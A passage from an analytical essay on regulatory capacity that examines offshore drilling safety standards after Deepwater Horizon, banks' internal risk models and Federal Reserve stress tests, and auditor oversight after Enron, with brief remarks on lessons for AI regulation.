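API had also spent years resisting the kind of rule that followed the blowout. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required operators to show that they had a system for managing their hazards. MMS began trying to require something similar in the early 2000s. API favoured voluntary practices, although many companies in the Gulf already worked under systems for managing hazards in the North Sea and Canada. It also opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule, which would have helped officials identify risks.

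The Minerals Management Service (MMS) turned American Petroleum Institute (API) standards into law through incorporation by reference. Its regulations named a particular edition of each document, so a new edition had no legal force until the agency amended the regulation. MMS had given itself the power to adopt a new edition without first asking for public comment if it judged that the changes were minor, improved safety or reflected new industry technology, and did not cost companies too much.

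On 28 April 2010, while oil was still flowing from the well, MMS adopted 21 revised documents in this way. The Federal Register's *Update of Revised and Reaffirmed Documents Incorporated by Reference* (2010) also lists 17 "reaffirmed" documents, meaning existing standards that an API committee had reviewed and decided still applied.

### How Recommended Practice 75 became mandatory

Interior abolished MMS in June 2010 and moved its work to a new Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE). On 15 October the new bureau published a rule requiring each operator to have a safety and environmental management system, or SEMS. Under the rule as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, an operator's programme must address the elements of API's Recommended Practice 75, along with some further requirements in the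 same part of the regulations.

Officials had drafted a narrower version of the rule before the blowout, which fits Balleisen's observation that a crisis can revive stalled reforms. The draft described all the elements of Recommended Practice 75 but did not propose to make all of them binding. Several commenters asked for the whole document to be binding, and BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) explains that the bureau agreed.

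Recommended Practice 75 is a guide to running a company's safety programme, including analysing hazards, training staff, writing operating procedures and controlling changes to equipment. It does not specify how strong the cement in a given well must be. API warns in its notes to the *Recommended Practice for Development of a Safety and Environmental Management Program* (2004) that its publications "necessarily address problems of a general nature". Once the practice became mandatory, every operator had to have procedures, but each still decided much of what its procedures required. The government therefore left some of the rule's requirements to API, which left them to the companies.

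The wording caused another difficulty, because a recommended practice uses "should" where it leaves room for judgement. A companion rule on drilling safety, also issued in October 2010, made "should" mean "must" wherever it appeared in an incorporated document. An API official said that the word occurred in about 80,000 places, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* column, which treated the agency's retreat from this approach in August 2012 as a blunder averted. API had an interest in the outcome, but the problem was real. Converting every "should" creates thousands of duties that nobody drafted as duties, and some may conflict. If the word stays advisory, naming the document in a regulation may oblige a company to do very little. To avoid both problems, officials have to go through the text and decide which recommendations ought to be binding, which takes the time and expertise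 that incorporation was supposed to save.

In April 2013 Interior added requirements of its own in a second SEMS rule, which gave workers authority to stop unsafe work and required audits by outside firms. But Interior could not revise Recommended Practice 75, because API owned the text and the copyright. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, noted that API had reaffirmed the document in 2008 and 2013 but had not updated it since 2004. The board recommended that API change the document, which federal law had made binding.

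### What the government gained and gave up

Adopting the industry standard was quick and spared officials from repeating work that engineers had already done. Many companies also knew the text already. The agency was unlikely to write a better standard from scratch in six months, given that its inspectors would have hired an oil company to contain a spill.

API's authorship of the underlying document is poor evidence that the rule served API. API had fought mandatory safety management for years before the government used that document to impose it. Carpenter and Moss test for corrosive capture by looking for a rule that companies have weakened, and this rule was stricter than what it replaced.

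The arrangement caused problems later. API could leave the text unchanged for a decade, and officials who wanted it changed had to persuade API or write rules that worked around it. The same problem may arise with the European standards for AI. Interior continued to rely on outside standards after the 2010 rule, though it could have treated that rule as a stopgap and used the following years to build up its own staff and write a replacement. In June 2026 it incorporated 23 more private standards and updated 40 others, according to the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). The standards came from API and three other bodies and cover oil and gas measurement and safety factors in design. Many such details are probably best left to engineers, so whether anyone in government can tell a weak standard from a good one matters more than the number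 of standards.

### Paying for engineers

In 2011 Interior split BOEMRE in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety. A separate office already collected the revenue.

Congress let the new bureaus pay more for scarce skills. BOEM's *Special Salary Rates for Key Positions* lists higher rates for petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf region, initially until September 2013. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the offices it surveyed at Interior still struggled to fill vacancies, particularly for petroleum engineers and geologists, and many reported losing staff to the industry. Pay was one cause, and another was that Interior took longer to hire people than oil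 companies did.

Officials in Interior's onshore bureau told GAO in 2015 that the extra pay had been somewhat effective, especially for inspectors. A year later GAO reported that Interior had not evaluated whether its efforts worked. The special rates may well have helped, but nobody can say by how much. They are still in place in 2026 and, according to BSEE's list, now also cover inspectors and civil engineers.

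### The well-control rule changes with the government

BSEE's most important technical rule concerns blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well when it gets out of control. The bureau issued the rule in 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon's preventer failed to stop the spill. It set requirements for the equipment's design, performance and reliability.

The Interior Department revised the rule in 2019, during President Trump's first term. The department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* stresses that 274 of the 342 original provisions stayed the same and that none of the changes contradicted any of the 424 recommendations made after the disaster. Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule* reports that API welcomed the revision. The number of unchanged provisions is a weak measure of how much the revision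 affected safety, because one requirement on whether a preventer can close may matter more than fifty on paperwork. In 2023, under President Biden, the department said the 2019 revision had weakened certain safety provisions, and it reversed or amended some of them.

After Trump returned to office, an order from the interior secretary called for the 2023 rule to be suspended, revised or rescinded, and BSEE (2025) put a revision on its agenda. The proposal followed in February 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, it would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed preventer. Operators would also no longer have to submit the qualifications of the independent firms that certify some of their equipment unless BSEE asked for them.

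These changes are modest, and engineers could reasonably disagree about them. But BSEE understood blowout preventers throughout the period from 2016 to 2026, and it still changed its position each time the White House changed hands. This suggests that expertise did not decide the content of the rule.

### Putting the regulator back together

The National Commission had recommended an independent safety authority. BSEE was separate from the leasing bureau, but both answered to the interior secretary. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan asks whether the response to the spill was effective or merely symbolic, and warns that symbolic reforms can persuade people that a problem has gone away.

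Some evidence suggests that the split had an effect. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said it put a safety official in regular meetings with the department's political leaders, where safety had previously come up mainly after accidents. But the government's wish for more oil could still influence the separate bureau. When BSEE revised its production equipment rules in 2018, the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018) listed "facilitating energy dominance" as one of the aims.

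On 10 July 2026 an interior secretary reunited the agency by signing an order, just as an earlier secretary had divided it. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merges BOEM and BSEE to save on duplicated management, and leaves revenue collection separate. The department argued that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to companies' mistakes rather than to how MMS was organised. The National Commission did blame BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, for the immediate causes, but it also called for fundamental reform to secure the regulator's political autonomy and technical expertise.

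The merger followed heavy staff losses. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that the two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026. The administration proposed cutting that to 874 while leasing more of the seabed and opening it to mining. BSEE's top safety official in Alaska had written in a public comment that staffing there was "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after the comment made the news. Cruickshank thought that a merged agency could still give safety priority if its leaders wanted to. The merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, soon left for Halliburton, according to Patteson (2026) in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*. Kwak's account of shared outlooks gives reason to watch such career moves, though this one does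 not show that Giacona favoured the industry in office.

Congress has resisted some of the cuts. The administration asked for $143.4 million for BSEE for fiscal 2026, and a House bill would have provided $211.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Energy Agency Appropriations, FY2026*.

Staff shortages have already affected oversight. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (5 November 2026) found that BSEE had met its target for unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years, partly because it lacked staff. The rules on companies' spill response plans date from 1997. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it was created in 2011, but in May 2026 the proposal it had drafted, which included lessons from Deepwater Horizon, was stalled within its own department, Interior.

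### Is drilling safer?

The best evidence that regulation matters comes from before the blowout. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both regions. The National Commission took this as a sign that regulation and company culture made the difference. That inference is reasonable, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of regulation and culture from each other, or from differences in the kind of work done in each region.

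The lack of a comparable spill since 2010 is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Before Deepwater Horizon, the Gulf had gone about 30 years without a major spill. At an average rate of one every 30 years, the chance of going 16 years without a major spill would be about 59 per cent (e^(−16/30)), even if safety had not improved.

Smaller accidents would be more informative because there are more of them. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or between five and six a year. A lasting fall in that rate, adjusted for the number and depth of wells drilled, could show within several years that drilling had become safer. It would still be hard to attribute the fall to Recommended Practice 75, because the government also changed the drilling rules, the equipment requirements and the regulator itself in the years after the spill.

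## Banks after 2008: companies' own risk models and the regulator's

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who take losses before depositors and other lenders do. Regulators set a minimum because deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout tempt banks to borrow too much. From 2007, the largest banks estimated the numbers that determined how much capital the law made them hold. This gave them more say over their own regulation than offshore operators, who decided much of what their own safety procedures required. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank and a supervisor of the country's largest banks, built its own models to test whether those banks had enough capital.

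### How Basel II used banks' estimates

The Basel accords are agreements among bank supervisors that countries write into their own law. The first, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. It sorted assets into a few categories, each with a fixed risk weight. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent whether the borrower was sound or close to collapse. Banks could therefore earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a category, which paid higher interest but required no more capital.

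Basel II was meant to correct this. Banks could keep fixed weights, known as the standard approach, or adopt the "internal ratings-based" approach, which let them use their own measures of credit risk. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes these measures as "primary inputs to the capital calculation". The most important input is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its debts within a year. Regulators set the other inputs in the simpler version of the approach, while banks using the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time.

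The argument for letting banks use their own risk models was reasonable. Banks know their borrowers far better than any supervisor does, and a capital rule that follows risk doesn't penalise safe lending. Regulators kept control of the capital formula and had to approve each bank's models.

### One loan, two estimates

Consider a loan of €100 million to a company, with 2.5 years to run, on which the bank would lose 45 per cent if the borrower defaulted. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook sets out the Basel formula in *Risk-weighted Assets for Corporate, Sovereign, and Bank Exposures*. Slightly rearranged, the capital required per euro lent is:

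K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × A

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan lost in a default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and A adjusts for the length of the loan. Both R and A depend partly on PD. The term beginning with N gives the share of borrowers with a given PD that would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the average loss, which banks are supposed to cover in other ways.

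| | Bank estimates PD at 1% | Bank estimates PD at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss on €100 million of such loans | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Minus the average loss | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Adjustment for length of loan | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by about a quarter, so the bank could now lend about €133 million with the original €7.39 million of capital. The standard approach would have required €8 million with either estimate.

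A supervisor would struggle to show that the lower estimate was wrong. Among 1,000 such borrowers, an average of ten would default each year if the true probability were 1 per cent, and five if it were 0.5 per cent. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a few years of low defaults would fit both estimates.

### German companies with loans under both rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) avoided this problem in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, covering 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had chosen to use their own models. German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its models and others still under fixed weights. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups, but only those for loans under its models affected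 how much capital it had to hold.

The study looked at companies that borrowed from two such banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate was used to set the capital requirement for its loan. The estimates used to set capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than the others, which reduced the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

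The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. For loans under the models, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of those loans defaulted, depending on the year. For loans still under fixed weights, they reported 2.6 per cent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent defaulted. If banks had used actual default rates for the loans under their models, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

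The gap is unlikely to be an honest mistake caused by the recession, because the recession should have made both sets of estimates less accurate, and the gap lasted through the recovery. Banks also charged more interest on the loans under their models, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they knew about risk they were not reporting. The interest rates are weaker evidence, because the researchers had to infer them from repayments and could do so for only a fraction of the loans.

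Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates for loans made after the reform fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans made the year before it. They liken this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They do not allege fraud, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The bias was also worse under the advanced version of the approach, which left more to the bank.

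Supervisors had examined these models before approving them. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and examiners held back those that performed poorly. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who checked mainly how well the models ranked borrowers would have been satisfied. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and there were too few examiners to review them all at once.

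### Several banks' estimates of one American loan

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared banks in the United States that had lent to the same borrower through the same syndicated loan, a large loan that several banks share. They used data that federal supervisors collect on shared loans of $20 million or more, covering 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimated default probability was from the median estimate among the banks reporting on it.

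One bank's risk estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a lower requirement, tended to report lower risk. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with risk estimates 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates differed by up to one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

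Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time to test whether those with little capital were simply more optimistic than their peers, and found that a bank's risk estimates still moved with its capital. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. Optimism alone would not easily explain either pattern. The study compared banks with each other and did not check their estimates against later defaults, so it cannot show which banks were right, though the German study can. Together, the two studies make a strong case that the incentive distorted the estimates.

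The two studies seem to disagree about where the distortion was greatest. Behn and colleagues found it was greatest among the safest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos among the riskier ones, yet both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula, which is steepest at low probabilities of default. The results may differ because the German study measured proportional gaps and the American one used percentage points. Understating a 5 per cent risk by a tenth produces a gap of half a percentage point, while understating a 0.5 per cent risk by a fifth produces a gap of only a tenth of a point.

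Both studies relied on data that public authorities already collected. A supervisor who examined one bank's model at a time could miss a bias that was visible in a comparison of several banks' estimates for the same borrower. Routine comparison is therefore an obvious remedy. AI regulators could compare companies' own safety evaluations in the same way if several companies had to report on the same test. Plosser and Santos warn that routine comparison may backfire if banks begin to report what they expect other banks to report. They also note that American rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly.

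### JPMorgan changes its model

Banks also use models to limit their traders. Value-at-risk estimates the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days, such as the worst one in 20. In January 2012 the investment office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The cause was a huge position in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when borrowers default. At the end of the month the bank brought in a new model, and the office's value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. That put the office back under its limit, and traders kept adding to the position, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

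The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed these events in a 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The bank's own task force found that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers where its author had intended their average. The error probably halved the model's measure of volatility. No one has shown that the mistake was deliberate, but if it had doubled the figure instead, somebody would surely have checked the spreadsheet.

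The bank's national supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received reports of both the breach and the coming change of model but did not follow up on them. Like the FAA with the redesigned flight software, it had been told of the change but did not grasp its importance.

### Ten weeks in 2009

By early 2009 investors no longer believed the banks' published capital ratios. On 25 February the Fed and the other federal bank regulators began a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups, and on 7 May they published each bank's results. They estimated that the 19 would lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened, and told ten of them to add a total of $75 billion in capital.

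More than 150 supervisors, examiners, analysts and economists worked on the test, or about eight for each bank. The government did not yet have a full set of models, so the banks made the first projections of their losses, using scenarios and ranges of loss rates supplied by the supervisors. The supervisors then compared the projections across banks, checked them against their own benchmarks and changed those they thought too optimistic.

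Governments rarely produce a technical test this fast after a crisis. The regulators could do it because they already employed the people they needed, had examiners stationed inside the largest banks and had the legal right to see confidential loan records. They also had the Treasury's promise to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors. Confidence in the banks recovered afterwards, but that promise makes it hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the test.

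The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the Fed's test annual. Over the next few years, economists and analysts at the Fed's Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks built models that project each bank's losses without relying on the bank's own forecasts, and a separate team checks their work. Large banks now have to file detailed data in a standard format, much of it loan by loan. The Fed also gained the power to stop a bank from paying money out to shareholders, and in 2012 it used that power to reject a plan from Citigroup. But in 2015 the Fed's inspector general warned that the checking of models might depend too much on a few key people.

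### How the test runs

The Fed first describes an imaginary recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed then runs its models on data from each of the 32 banks in the test. The models project the bank's loan and trading losses, income and expenses over nine quarters, and use these to project its capital ratio over the same period.

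The size of the fall, plus a year of planned dividends, determines the bank's "stress capital buffer", which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent. If a bank starts with a ratio of 12 per cent and drops to 8.5 per cent at its lowest point, and its planned dividends equal another 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 per cent. It therefore needs a ratio of 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 per cent. The buffer is always at least 2.5 per cent, and the very largest banks have a further surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

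Under Basel II, a bank could lower its capital requirement by estimating lower risk. When the government makes the estimate with its own model, the bank supplies only data, which examiners can check. This removes the motive to bias the estimate downward, though the government's model can still be wrong.

### Secrecy and its critics

For years the Fed described its models only in outline. Banks objected that this left them unable to calculate their requirements in advance or to find and challenge errors. In December 2024 industry groups sued, arguing that the Fed was breaking the law on how agencies make rules. In a statement included in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs blame flawed and undisclosed models for "unnecessary volatility in capital requirements" and more expensive credit. Large banks had long wanted disclosure, and Hintze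 (2026) notes that they had allies inside the Fed, including Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021.

Critics reply that a bank that knows the model can prepare for the test instead of for a recession. If the published equations underestimate losses on one kind of property loan, banks will make more of those loans. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports this concern, and the German evidence gives it some support. In Germany, banks that used their own models increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, especially to the borrowers whose risk they most understated.

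Besides raising questions of fairness, secrecy prevents outsiders from finding a model's mistakes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that the Fed's own risk models are dangerous too. A single official model does carry a risk, because an error in it affects every bank in the same direction, whereas the errors of 32 banks using 32 models may partly cancel out.

The scenario in a stress test can also be wrong. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had short-term rates staying low or falling, and the bank had not yet entered the annual test anyway. Supervisors had also seen many of the bank's problems and had not made it fix them. The Fed's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank, about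 three times the average for similar banks.

### The Fed opens its models

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models for comment. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the material includes equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. Michelle Bowman, now vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

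The first effect was a delay in updating banks' buffers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze them until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. For the 2026 test itself, it mostly reused the previous year's models, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, had opposed putting the models out for comment because he expected the tests to stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called the freeze an example of that stagnation. One year's delay during a change of system is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, but the final rules will require a new round of comment whenever the Fed wants to change a model materially.

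Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the Fed's June stress test than in any year since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. The result alone cannot show whether the banks have become safer, the scenario was easier on them, or they have learned what the test rewards.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will ask for comments on the scenarios every year, and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of the bank's last two stress test results. Bao (2026) writes on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 per cent less volatile without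 materially changing their overall level. Barr cast the only vote against and said the reform would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the tests to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Averaging alone could produce the promised 50 per cent cut in volatility. The change from one two-year average to the next is half the difference between two results two years apart. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is therefore half as large as before, whether or not the models have improved. Some of the old volatility was probably noise, which banks were right to dislike. But when a bank becomes riskier, its requirement will now rise more slowly.

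The comment process may matter more in the long run. In February 2026, the securities industry's trade association and several other business groups sent the Fed a detailed letter on its models (SIFMA 2026). Few public interest groups employ people who can argue about the equations in a loan-loss model. If the comments come mostly from banks, the Fed could face what Wagner calls information capture. It is better able to cope than most agencies because it has its own economists and the data to test what the banks tell it.

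### A floor under banks' own models

Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the crisis, kept internal models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirement. The Basel II text published by the Bank for International Settlements already contained temporary floors, which began at 95 per cent of the requirement under the old rules and fell to 80 per cent. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a permanent "output floor", under which a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models may not be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give.

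For the €100 million loan, the standard approach requires €8 million, and 72.5 per cent of that is €5.8 million. The floor applies to a bank's total, not to single loans, so suppose that every loan in the bank were like this one. With an estimate of 1 per cent, the requirement is €7.39 million, and the floor has no effect. With an estimate of 0.5 per cent, the requirement would be €5.57 million, and the floor raises it to €5.8 million. Halving the estimate still cuts the bank's capital requirement by more than a fifth. The floor limits the damage from extreme bias but not from moderate bias, and supervisors can apply it without understanding any of the bank's models.

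The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. American law was already stricter in one respect, since Dodd-Frank prevents large banks from using their models to go below the requirements that apply to banks generally. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop using banks' internal models for credit risk, as part of a plan that would have raised capital requirements. Banks fought the plan hard. In March 2026 the Fed and the two other federal bank regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the new proposals.

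## Auditors after Enron, and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A bank that estimates its own risks has a reason to make them look small. Outside auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because companies usually choose and pay them, and an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to please the company. American securities law has required independent audits of listed companies since the 1930s, and for decades it left the accounting profession to manage this conflict. Congress took much of that job away from the profession in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, but still let companies hire and pay their auditors. In 2009 a team of economists began an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what happens when companies neither choose nor pay their auditors.

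### Enron's auditor

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of business off its books through outside partnerships. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had set up and run some of them. Arthur Andersen, one of the country's five largest accounting firms, had audited the accounts.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Andersen also did extensive internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of the partnership deals that its auditors then had to judge. Enron called this "an integrated audit", and most of its directors found the arrangement reassuring.

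Andersen had the expertise to see what was wrong. Carl Bass, who worked in a unit that advised the firm's other auditors on difficult questions, began complaining about Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss Enron, including Fastow's conflicts of interest. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks (Fox News, 2015). The following month, Andersen removed Bass from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. Large fees alone would not prove that Andersen approved the accounts to keep a client, but Bass's removal is more direct evidence.

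A committee of Enron's directors was supposed to protect the independence of the company's auditor, Andersen. It reviewed that independence every year, but none of the members the subcommittee interviewed had ever phoned Andersen. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and that auditors who did so "would not last very long". If he was right, asking Andersen about its independence was of little use.

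Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then only four large firms remained.

### A profession that checked itself

Before Enron, accountants wrote the rules for audits and checked whether other accountants followed them. Their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), issued the auditing standards, and in early 2002 a partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers chaired the committee that wrote them. Audit firms reviewed each other's work in a programme run by the Public Oversight Board, a private body founded in 1977, as the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* explains.

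The Public Oversight Board voted to disband in January 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had worked out a plan with the AICPA to reorganise the profession's self-regulation and had not consulted the board. Witnesses told the Senate Banking Committee that earlier attempts to oversee auditors had run into trouble when contributors withheld voluntary funding.

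The Senate Banking Committee thought consulting had made the conflict of interest worse. Its report on the reform bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), gives SEC figures for the five largest firms. Between 1988 and 1999, accounting and auditing fell from 55 to 31 per cent of their average revenue, while management consulting rose from 22 to 50 per cent. Companies corrected their published accounts about 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and about 150 times a year in 1999 and 2000. These trends fit the committee's explanation but do not prove it, because the stock market boom of the late 1990s also gave managers more reason to exaggerate profits.

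### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints the board's five members, two of whom must be accountants. They work full time and may not take money from accounting firms, except ordinary retirement payments.

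Before auditing a public company, a firm must register with the PCAOB and agree to provide documents and testimony on request. The PCAOB can write auditing standards, inspect firms, fine them, and suspend or cancel their registration. Its inspectors replaced a system in which firms reviewed each other. They inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

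Congress also tried to make sure that the PCAOB could afford good staff. Because it is not a federal agency, it can pay salaries that compete with those at accounting firms. The Interior Department could not offer competitive pay when it was trying to keep petroleum engineers. Public companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, roughly in proportion to their market value, so they cannot withhold money if they dislike what it is doing. But the SEC has to approve the budget, so the levy does not protect the PCAOB from the government.

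The act bars auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Partners must rotate off an audit after a few years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor instead of the company's managers, but the company still pays. The Banking Committee acknowledged that this was "arguably an inherent conflict", but it considered consulting a more serious conflict.

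### Interim standards that lasted two decades

The new regulator, the PCAOB, needed auditing standards immediately. In April 2003 it adopted the profession's own standards, as they stood on April 16, on what it called an "initial, transitional basis" to provide continuity. It said the standards would stay in force while it reviewed them, but set no end date.

The method was close to incorporation by reference, and it made the PCAOB similarly dependent on the standards' author. The PCAOB needed the AICPA's consent even to put the standards on its website, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*. But the PCAOB had full power to amend or replace the text, unlike the Interior Department with the American Petroleum Institute's safety guide. It did so for many subjects, including audit evidence and companies' dealings with their own insiders, but some of the most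 basic standards survived much longer.

| Standards adopted in 2003 | Replacement | When the replacement applies |
|---|---|---|
| Four general standards on the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and professional care | AS 1000, adopted in May 2024 | Financial years starting on or after 15 December 2024, or a year later for firms with 100 or fewer public clients |
| Standards on how a firm controls the quality of all its audits | QC 1000, adopted in May 2024 | From 15 December 2026 |

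The AICPA originally developed the four general standards (Federal Register, 2024), which had not changed significantly in more than 20 years (PCAOB, 2024). Their age alone is weak evidence that they were harmful, since an auditor's duty to be independent and careful does not go out of date quickly.

The delay over quality control is harder to excuse, because these standards govern how a firm trains and supervises everyone who does its audits. The PCAOB published its first paper on replacing them in 2019 and a proposal in 2022. It planned to bring in the new standard on 15 December 2025, the same day as the AICPA's updated version, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB updates general auditor responsibilities, quality control rules*. The PCAOB then postponed its standard by a year, so it was still enforcing the profession's 2003 text after the profession had adopted a newer one.

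The delay probably arose because replacing workable interim standards never becomes urgent when audit firms already know them and the regulator can always find something more pressing to do. Lack of authority cannot explain the delay, and neither can lack of money, since the PCAOB had an annual budget of about $400 million by 2025.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so it is hard to tell whether inspections have improved it. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* that inspections have played a significant role in raising audit quality over time, though he also asks whether the programme still suits modern audits. As chairman, he has an interest in speaking well of the PCAOB's work.

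The PCAOB's inspection results are only slightly better evidence. Its August 2026 reports on the six largest firms showed improvement (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). But the number of faults inspectors report depends on which audits they choose and how strict they are, as well as on how good the audits are.

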